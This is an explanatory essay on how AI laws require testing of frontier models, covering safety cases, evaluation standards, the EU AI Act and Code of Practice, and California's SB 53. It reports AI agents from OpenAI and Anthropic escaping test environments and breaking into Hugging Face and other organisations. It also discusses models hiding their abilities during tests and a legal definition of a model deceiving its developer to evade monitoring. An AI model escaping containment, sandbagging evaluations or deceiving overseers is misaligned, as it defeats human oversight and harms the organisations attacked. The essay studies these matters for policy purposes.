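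General-purpose AI seems to fit this description too. The leading developers are probably more alike than meat plants are, but their technology changes within months, and test scores are a poor substitute for measuring harm. Coglianese and Crum (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They would still require an AI-assisted car brake to pass the standard brake test, because it has one function, but they think uniform tests are poorly suited to models that people can use for almost anything. Lawmakers appear to agree, since *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes nearly all Western AI regulation so far as management-based.

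Some evidence suggests that such rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies which found that toxic air pollution was lower in American states with pollution-planning laws, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food-safety plans became compulsory. Researchers could count the pollution and the illnesses, but counting the cyberattacks that happened only because of a particular model would be much harder, so a failing plan for AI might go unnoticed for longer.

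A plan also has to be worth carrying out. Let $M$ be what a company gains from carrying out its plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. Let $P$ be the penalty that the company expects if it doesn't, meaning the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company that considers only its own interests will carry out the plan if

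$$M > -P.$$

Suppose that safeguards against hacking would cost a developer $20 million more than they save it, and that the fine for leaving them out is $50 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of noticing, $P$ is $5 million, and the developer can expect to save money by ignoring its plan. The safeguards become the cheaper choice only if the chance of detection exceeds 40%.

Forcing companies to act on what they find can also discourage them from looking. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company has a 10% chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million, so it expects to gain $100,000 from a study, before the cost of the study. If there is also a 10% chance of discovering a change that helps only the public, and the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it, the company expects to lose $100,000 and has a reason not to do the study. Coglianese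 and Lazer think regulators will usually have to enforce both the planning and the follow-up.

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires heavy users to plan how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out their plans or show them to the public. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of their projects. That is encouraging, but the facilities were describing their own conduct, and they may have carried out only the projects that saved them money. Safeguards that delay a profitable AI model are unlikely to save its developer money.

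### When to use rules and when to use principles

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Schuett and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale, with outcome and process duties generally closer to principles. Rules specify what companies must do and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and allow for better methods, but regulators need more skill to enforce them, and companies may not know in advance whether they comply.

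A rule can also miss its purpose. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable in an AI system. The system may still discriminate through postcodes, and developers who can't use data on race may find the discrimination harder to detect.

To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and colleagues ask how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. If people don't understand the risk or know how to reduce it, a detailed rule may impose costs without making anyone safer. Lawmakers must then decide who fills in the details, which depends on who has the expertise, how often the details will change and whether anyone can oversee the body that writes them.

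Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to the testing of leading AI models. At its most abstract, a duty might require "adequate methods" for testing a model. A more specific version would name evaluations and red teaming, list the abilities to examine, require outside testers and make developers consider the results when deciding on release. The most specific version would prescribe the whole protocol. Schuett and colleagues advise keeping the duty abstract for now, even in voluntary standards, because best practices don't exist yet and a developer's own staff know best how to bring out what its model can do.

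That last reason is weaker than it looks, because staff who know how to bring out a model's abilities also know how to leave them hidden, and their employer may prefer a low score. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but say it's unclear whether this favours rules or principles. It could favour rules because companies can't be trusted to interpret principles, or principles because companies will game rules.

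They advise beginning with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. As best practices emerge, more of the law should turn into rules. American nuclear regulation moved the other way. It began with detailed requirements, but these failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and still seemed too burdensome, so from the 1990s regulators relied more on principles. The military had developed nuclear technology, and the government at first knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

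At the end of 2026, there is still no agreed method for testing whether a model is safe, but some smaller matters are settled enough to write rules about. A law could leave the choice of test open and still require every report to state the model's version, its tools and computing time, and the number of trials. In 2024, Schuett and colleagues likewise thought lawmakers could already specify categories of information for developers to report.

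### Safety cases and their assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the cyberattack duty, the main claim might be that releasing the model through an API won't give serious help to attackers. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary skills. If the model has them, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards stop outsiders from using them and that nobody can steal the weights.

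Each claim needs its own evidence. Hacking tests assess the model's skills, attempts to get round the filters test the safeguards, and a security audit checks protection against theft. If a hacking test becomes saturated, the developer has to find better evidence for the claim about skills, but lawmakers don't have to change the duty.

The danger is that a developer starts from the conclusion it wants and collects evidence to fit. Barnett and Thiergart propose a partial remedy in *Declare and Justify*. Developers would have to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except where this would help attackers, and justify them to outside experts. To infer from a failed hacking test that a model is safe, a developer has to assume at least that:

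- it has thought of every important way in which attackers could use the model
- a model that fails the test tasks can't carry out the real attacks
- its testers have brought out the model's full abilities, or at least as much as attackers could

Suppose a model fails a test that requires it to break into a network through software flaws. An attacker might still use the model to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. That attack doesn't require the skill the test measured, so the second assumption is false. A reviewer who had to approve the assumption might ask about such emails, but one who saw only the score would have no reason to.

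If the three assumptions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 73% chance that all of them were. To make claims about future models, the developer must also assume, for example, that it is tracking everything that could make its next model more capable, including better data, better training methods and more computing power. Barnett and Thiergart note that developers have no track record of accurate forecasts to support this.

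They suggest that regulators could halt development if a developer doesn't list its assumptions or can't justify them. They think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions above for misuse by people, but they don't see how anyone could currently do so for models that act on their own. Applied strictly, their proposal could therefore stop the development of advanced models whose safety case relies on such tests. People who expect catastrophe may welcome that, but lawmakers should understand this possible effect before adopting the proposal.

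A milder version would give a test no credit for conclusions that depend on an unjustified assumption. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that it can monitor the model and shut it down. This rule follows from Barnett and Thiergart's view that a test with unjustified assumptions supports no conclusion beyond the test itself. A developer could still leave its most doubtful assumption off the list, so reviewers would need to look for missing assumptions as well as judge the stated ones.

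### Standards for a good test

Lawmakers can also set standards for evidence without naming the test that must produce it. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes four criteria for evaluations of general-purpose AI.

A test has internal validity if its result is true of the model under the test conditions. Suppose a model completes one hacking task in ten on Monday and three in ten on Tuesday. The testers need more runs before they can report a rate. They should also show that the answers weren't in the training data.

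External validity is the degree to which a test's result holds outside the test, and Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of it. They criticise Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests without accounting for users who remove its safeguards, which can be done cheaply by fine-tuning. The result might have been accurate for the model as Meta released it, but it was weak evidence about the risk after release. Testers can improve external validity by involving experts on the danger, using strong methods to elicit the model's capabilities, and recording how the test differs from real conditions.

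A test is reproducible if someone else using the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result. It is portable if other organisations can easily run it on their own equipment and on other models. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software helps make tests portable by giving testers a common way to run and score evaluations. Without portability, a regulator might have the legal right to repeat a developer's test but need weeks of engineering to do it.

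A developer could meet these criteria with a hacking test, a human trial or a method that doesn't exist yet. But the criteria can conflict. Sharing a test's questions and code makes it easier to reproduce but also easier to leak, so Paskov and colleagues call for secure release. They also accept that some evaluations can't be made reproducible, and want testers to justify this carefully.

The criteria also can't be used to determine whether a regulator has enough evidence. A hacking test could meet all four and leave out password theft, and an excellent set of hacking tests could leave out biological weapons entirely. The criteria are therefore most useful for rejecting bad evidence. A separate duty is still needed to establish which risks the developer must address.

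### Uncertainty and comparability

Open duties are harder for companies to plan around. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies and surveys in which doubts about what the EU's AI Act means led companies to hesitate over investment and prepare unevenly. Schuett and colleagues, however, argue that only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and that these companies are rich enough to cope. That is persuasive for OpenAI or Google, but much less so for a small firm that builds a product on their models and has its own duties.

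Regulators can reduce the uncertainty with guidance and with sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator launched the first sandbox in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions have since copied it. But Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies fear a sandbox for AI won't protect them from penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

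Schuett and colleagues point out that a principle can lead to too much compliance or too little, depending on a company's appetite for risk. When its requirements are unclear, a cautious developer may delay a harmless model, while a reckless one may decide that its dangerous model is "acceptably" safe. The developers that most need a firm limit are therefore the most likely to interpret a principle in their own favor.

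Results from standard tests are less comparable than they seem, which partly answers another objection, that regulators can't compare results if every developer chooses its own tests. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the gap between two leading models depended heavily on the setup. A regulator also doesn't always need a ranking, because the law might require only that each model be safe enough.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Without a common measure, it is hard to tell whether an industry is becoming safer or whether one developer is much worse than the rest. New York's shared formula, despite its faults, let researchers pool the audits.

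### Weak regulators

A regulator with few experts may be unable to tell a good safety case from a bad one. Schuett and colleagues assume it is easier to judge a company's methods than to write detailed rules for them, and that regulators can borrow experts until they have enough of their own. The assumption is plausible. METR, for example, could point out weaknesses in Anthropic's account of its risks without a universal method for assessing AI developers. But borrowed experts may depend on the developers for money or future work.

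Inspectors also need expertise, even when they are on site. The US Department of Agriculture has inspectors in every meat plant it oversees, but a 2002 government review cited by Coglianese and Lazer found that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans.

Fixed rules don't make up for a weak regulator. New York's consumer department overlooked most of the possible problems that the state's auditors found, though the rules did make the department's mistakes easier to expose.

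The power to refuse permission helps a regulator more than the power to ask questions. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains how this works for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration requires trials and uses the results to decide whether a company can sell a drug, so companies do more testing than they otherwise would. They also have a reason to behave well over many years, because they will need approval for their next drug. An AI regulator with the same power could reject a weak safety case without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

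Carpenter and Ezell warn that drug approval depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is a definite molecule, regulators can see who is testing it, and they know most of what might go wrong, such as liver damage. An AI model may change after approval, and nobody knows all the harms it could cause. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works better when there are few companies to watch, a condition the AI industry does meet.

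So regulators can probably enforce an open duty if the developer has to prove its case and the regulator has expert staff, good access and the power to say no. Without these conditions, an open duty is likely to be weaker than a fixed test that outsiders can check.

### Developers' own standards and their paperwork

If developers choose the tests, they may end up deciding how much danger the public must accept. Supporters of open duties can answer that the law can set the standard, such as how much help with cyberattacks is too much, and let the developer decide how to show that its model meets it. Coglianese and Crum would also let regulators tighten control over companies with a bad record, for instance by requiring approval of their safety plans.

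In practice the method and the standard are hard to separate. "Serious help" might mean that a novice can break into one small company, or that an expert works twice as fast. A developer that tests only whether novices can break in has in effect decided that speeding up experts doesn't matter. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague criteria are hard to enforce consistently, and that inspectors who have grown too close to a company can exploit them in its favour. Lawmakers can't define every term in advance, but they can require the regulator to publish its interpretations, so that a company's own interpretation doesn't become the standard.

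The paperwork objection is that a risk-management process can become a checkbox exercise as easily as a test can, so Gebru and colleagues' complaint also applies to their own side. Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may "go through the motions" and say some form of auditing is necessary. They think an audit can improve a plan as well as check it. In 2018, for example, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. An outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have suggested more testing at night.

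An auditor who checks only that the risk management plan exists adds paperwork. Schuett's earlier article, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), therefore suggests requiring companies to evaluate whether their risk management works. They could count incidents to evaluate how well it prevents common faults, but the rule of three shows that a year without a rare disaster proves very little about how well it prevents them.

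A regulator could instead plant a fault in a test model, as in the auditing games, and see whether the company's process finds it. This would be much more informative than reading the plan, but it would show only that the company can find the kind of fault the regulator thought to plant.

### Combining fixed tests with open examination

Lawmakers can use more than one of the six forms. American meat plants have to follow their own safety plans, and the Department of Agriculture also set limits for *E. coli* and salmonella. Tests against these limits would be inadequate alone, because they cover a limited number of samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. But they help inspectors check whether plans that look good on paper work in practice.

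For the cyberattack duty, a mixed law could contain four parts:

1. Every developer runs the same small set of hacking tasks, both on a standard setup and on the strongest setup it can build, and gives the regulator both scores.
2. The developer submits a safety case with its assumptions, using any further methods it likes, and the regulator or outside examiners can test whatever they think it has missed.
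3. A technical body reviews the common tasks on a fixed schedule, and replaces them sooner if they leak or become saturated.
4. A developer that considers a common task misleading still runs it, but can explain why and offer better evidence.

The main risk is that no one tests anything beyond the common tasks, just as nearly every published audit in New York covered only the listed groups. The law can reduce this risk by treating the two possible results differently. If a model completes the tasks, the developer would need strong safeguards before release. A model's failure to complete them is weaker evidence, so it should only allow the developer to continue to the open examination. Companies would probably still advertise that failure, and the regulator should be able to stop them from presenting it as proof of safety.

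The common tests should also measure something the developer controls. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that the salmonella limits exceeded the Department of Agriculture's powers, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. A developer could object in the same way if it failed a test because of a tool a customer had added. Tests of the finished product would have to apply to the company that built that product.

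Scheduled revision is easier if the list of tasks isn't in the statute, because a test can become saturated before a legislature passes an amendment. Schuett and colleagues note that voluntary standards bodies can also be slow when many members have to agree. Paskov and colleagues propose a task force of independent researchers, housed within the institutions that the AI Act created, to keep evaluation standards up to date. They think standards that can't adapt may do more harm than good. However, frequent changes burden developers, who need time to prepare for each new version.

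A duty to explain departures is useful only if the regulator can reject the explanation. Otherwise developers will soon submit the same standard text each time. If the regulator publishes the explanations it accepts and rejects, with secrets removed, other companies can learn what the duty requires in practice. If the regulator receives several good explanations for the same departure, that would suggest the common task needs replacing.

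## What EU law fixes and what it leaves open

The EU's AI Act combines several of the six forms of requirement. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, 100 times the threshold for general-purpose models as a whole. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act does not specify a benchmark or a pass mark. This is largely what Gebru and colleagues had recommended.

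### "Standardised" and "state of the art"

The main testing duty, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is to evaluate a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol becomes standard when many organisations agree to run it the same way. That agreement takes time, but the best ways of testing AI can change within months.

Suppose most developers test their models on the same hacking tasks with the same limit on computing time. One developer then finds that its new model solves twice as many tasks if it can work ten times as long. Someone could argue that either version of the test meets only half of the requirement, because the common one no longer reflects the state of the art and the developer's own isn't standardised.

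The same provision requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red teaming, so lawmakers can hardly have meant that every step must follow a set protocol. A workable interpretation is that developers should standardise how they run and report tests, and change the tasks as methods improve. But the wording leaves room for a court to put more weight on "standardised".

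Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. A developer could therefore run excellent tests and still break the law, for example by failing to report a serious security breach.

### Three ways to show compliance

Developers can rely on an approved code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

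The Code of Practice dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Following it helps a developer demonstrate compliance but isn't conclusive evidence, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A harmonised standard has a stronger effect, because a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers.

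That presumption would give companies certainty, but it could also bring back the problem of fixed tests. If a harmonised standard named a hacking test that later became saturated, developers could keep relying on it until someone revised the standard. The risk would be smaller if the standard covered only how to run and document tests.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Meta therefore has to justify its own approach. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code is becoming the standard even for companies that rejected it, such as Meta.

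### What the Code says about testing

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that applies to models with systemic risk. On most subjects, it sets a duty and leaves the developer a good deal of choice.

| Subject | What signatories must do | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | How to identify other systemic risks |
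| Methods | Run evaluations at or above the state of the art, including some open-ended testing | Benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies, simulations or other suitable methods |
| Elicitation | At least match the relevant attackers and the way people are likely to use the model | Prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning |
| Acceptable risk | Define measurable levels of risk and add a safety margin | Where the limits lie and how large the margin is |
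| Reporting | Give the AI Office a report that justifies the release | The arguments and much of the evidence |

The elicitation duty is close to the standard that Barnett and Thiergart thought testing for misuse should meet. To match potential attackers, a developer that plans to publish its model's weights must fine-tune the model as they could. The developer must also try to reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during tests. But the developer writes the scenarios that determine which attackers are relevant, so it can meet a much lower standard if it considers only amateurs rather than a government's hackers.

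Open-ended testing is meant to reveal unexpected behaviour and the limits of what a model can do. The Code doesn't specify how much of the testing must be open-ended. A developer could run a thorough benchmark and do very little open-ended testing, although the AI Office could object that this was inadequate for the risk.

The Code also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024. It leaves out the fourth, portability, which could matter if the AI Office wants to repeat a developer's evaluation.

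Discrimination gets less attention than it did in the 2023 brief. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk, but bias isn't one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A developer could conclude that its model's bias isn't a systemic risk and test for it much less.

### Reports instead of performance targets

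The third draft of the Code replaced numerical performance indicators with reporting duties. The indicators would have helped the AI Office compare companies, but they would also have given companies numbers to aim at.

The remaining numbers mostly concern procedure. For example, a developer's report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples help readers see what the scores mean, but they are very weak evidence of how often a model fails. If all five are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 45%, because $0.55^5\approx0.05$. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it would need one to check any claim about rare failures.

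The report resembles a safety case. In it, the developer has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how it tested the model and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the argument. Developers of the most capable models on the market generally have to update their reports at least every six months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or a better evaluation method casts doubt on the original justification.

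The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. This avoids the problem METR had when Anthropic redacted much of its published evidence. But the developer normally doesn't have to submit the report until it releases the model, and it doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office therefore lacks the routine power to withhold approval that makes drug regulation effective. It has to find a problem and act on it, possibly after millions of people have started using the model.

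### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions. One applies if a signatory can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, which might include a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why no outsider took part. This exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a signatory could make its search less successful by offering unattractive terms.

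The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must show that the new model:

- scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences
- doesn't create a materially different risk scenario
- has no known differences that would materially increase the risk

So a benchmark can help a developer avoid outside evaluation. A low score can come from poor elicitation, as many of the results on ARC-AGI-3 did, and a developer that wants the exception has no commercial reason to improve the elicitation. The other two conditions and a required safety margin reduce this danger. But they also depend on what the developer knows, and outside evaluators are useful partly because they find things the developer has missed.

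The earlier model may not have been through the Code's process either. The chapter accepts a model that was on the market before the chapter was published, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exception makes most sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined closely. It is harder to defend when a developer compares a new model with an old one that outsiders never examined closely.

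After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards and any available written reasoning. The "similarly safe" exception also applies to this requirement. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they usually can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms protect publication better than METR's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they cover only testing after release.

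### Proportionate scrutiny

Even a well-designed evaluation can take more work than it is worth. The Code requires scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, and developers don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at intervals during training and save the full assessment for release or a significant change. Smaller companies can provide less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

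The computing threshold makes proportionality harder to achieve. In a statement published with the chapter, Samwald and colleagues said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far less capable than the leading models. A full assessment of such a model might cost a small company a great deal and reveal little that evaluators hadn't already found in stronger models.

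But a less capable model can still be dangerous. If its weights can be downloaded and it has no effective safeguards, it could help an attacker more than a stronger model that its developer controls. A proportionate rule would therefore have to consider both the model's abilities and how people can get and alter it.

Samwald and colleagues suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, make it easier for developers to contest, or look at measures other than computing power, including capabilities. A capability threshold would probably need a standard test. The test would have a narrower role than certifying safety, but developers would have a reason to fail it, because a model that underperformed could escape the strictest duties.

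The AI Office's capacity also matters. Samwald and colleagues wanted its AI safety unit to have 100 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began. If 200 models were subject to the strictest duties, each of those 40 people would oversee five models, with at least four risks per model. Exempting low-risk models would leave them more time for the others.

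### The Commission's power to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the Act (text published by the Future of Life Institute), the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on developers' reports. It can do so if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.

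The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, explains what access it can demand. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, and may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that run it
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

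The developer must also remove technical obstacles that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for large tests.

None of this requires the evaluators to run a particular test. They could start with an ordinary hacking benchmark, suspect that the model had recognised it, and then suppress the internal features linked to that recognition. If a better method appeared, they could use it without a change to the regulation. The list doesn't include training data, which was decisive in Anthropic's auditing game, but it isn't exhaustive, and the Commission can request documents separately.

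The Commission may also require a developer to turn off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer might learn secret test questions and train its next model on them. Without the logs, however, the developer might not notice that someone had hijacked an evaluator's account and was copying the weights. The experts must therefore maintain suitable security, which the Commission has to assess before appointing them.

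The rules on independence are more specific than the Code's qualifications for outside evaluators, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to decide how much dependence to accept. A strict ban might exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

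Developers have safeguards too. When the Commission requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings with confidential material removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file.

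Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to refuse release, and the Commission must start the case.

### The first enforcement

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before it had formal powers, the office depended on cooperation. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. A developer now risks a fine just for blocking an evaluation.

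The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

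The office has sources of information besides the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build products on general-purpose models. Both groups are more likely to notice a breach than New York's job applicants were, because they work with the models or inside the companies.

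In the hardest case so far, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

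According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed questions. Its members include Samwald, Bengio and others who helped to write the Code.

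A benchmark score would answer none of these questions, which concern incidents, records and the company's response. The Belfer Center's researchers found these hard to trace from public documents. Voluntary disclosure wasn't enough for the AI Office, but the office, backed by a legal duty, could demand more without first choosing a test.

The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets a later deadline, unless the AI Office treats the poor monitoring as a separate failure.

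### The dispute over research

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that an investigation has raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers think this exclusion puts such tests outside the Act.

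Their argument looks strongest for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, an internal prototype OpenAI never intended to release. If the Act doesn't count it as a general-purpose model, it is hard to see how the duties for the most capable general-purpose models could apply to it. Lawmakers also had a reason for the exemption, since researchers need to build and test unfinished models without the paperwork required for a commercial release.

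However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from the "development" of models with systemic risk, as well as from their sale and use. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Signatories to the Code have also agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

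The word "development" doesn't settle the dispute, because it could cover only work on models that a company later sells or already has on the market. That reading would exclude a prototype kept inside the company, even if it is more dangerous than anything on sale. The exemption would be harder to use for any agents that ran on a model already on the EU market at the time. About 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its release date could matter.

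Formal investigations of both companies could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### Powers that remain untested

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's early choices will determine whether developers treat the Code as serious rules or a voluntary gesture. Politics may affect those choices, because most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July.

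The first formal evaluation with staff-level access would show whether the AI Office can use what it is entitled to see. The Office might need engineers who can run an unfamiliar model on the developer's own computers, and the developer's staff would know those systems far better.

A developer could also follow every procedure in the Code but set its own limit on acceptable risk too high. Suppose it sets the limit at doubling a novice's chance of carrying out a serious cyberattack, documents this carefully and releases a model just below the limit. Better access would help the Commission check the measurement, but it wouldn't settle whether doubling the chance is acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the Commission would have to defend one of its own, perhaps in court.

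## How US states and other countries require scrutiny

California also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and leaves more of the testing to them than the EU does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws modeled on it.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers of these models if the developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over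 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as a cyberattack it carries out unsupervised.

The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model crosses one, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds, name any tests or require the developer to hire an outsider. When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part.

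Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20 of 50 hacking tasks. A model that completes 15 needs none, even if the testers gave it too little time. A developer that set its limit at five would break the law by releasing the same model without the safeguards. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. The main check is publicity, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

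SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models a company uses only internally. The law defines a covered model by the computation used to train it, whether or not the company sells the model. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

### The case for "trust but verify"

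The best argument for trusting companies this far is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that lawmakers may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about which rules work. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify their claims.

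Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but the state can't act until someone suspects that a statement is false.

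The Carnegie report accepts that the law is only a first step. It recommends that California strengthen the evaluation ecosystem, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The report discloses that some contributors joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that administers the law after finishing their work on the report.

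### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
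- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such deception

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below this threshold. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is narrow and centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents broke into computers, but there is no sign that anyone was physically hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion.

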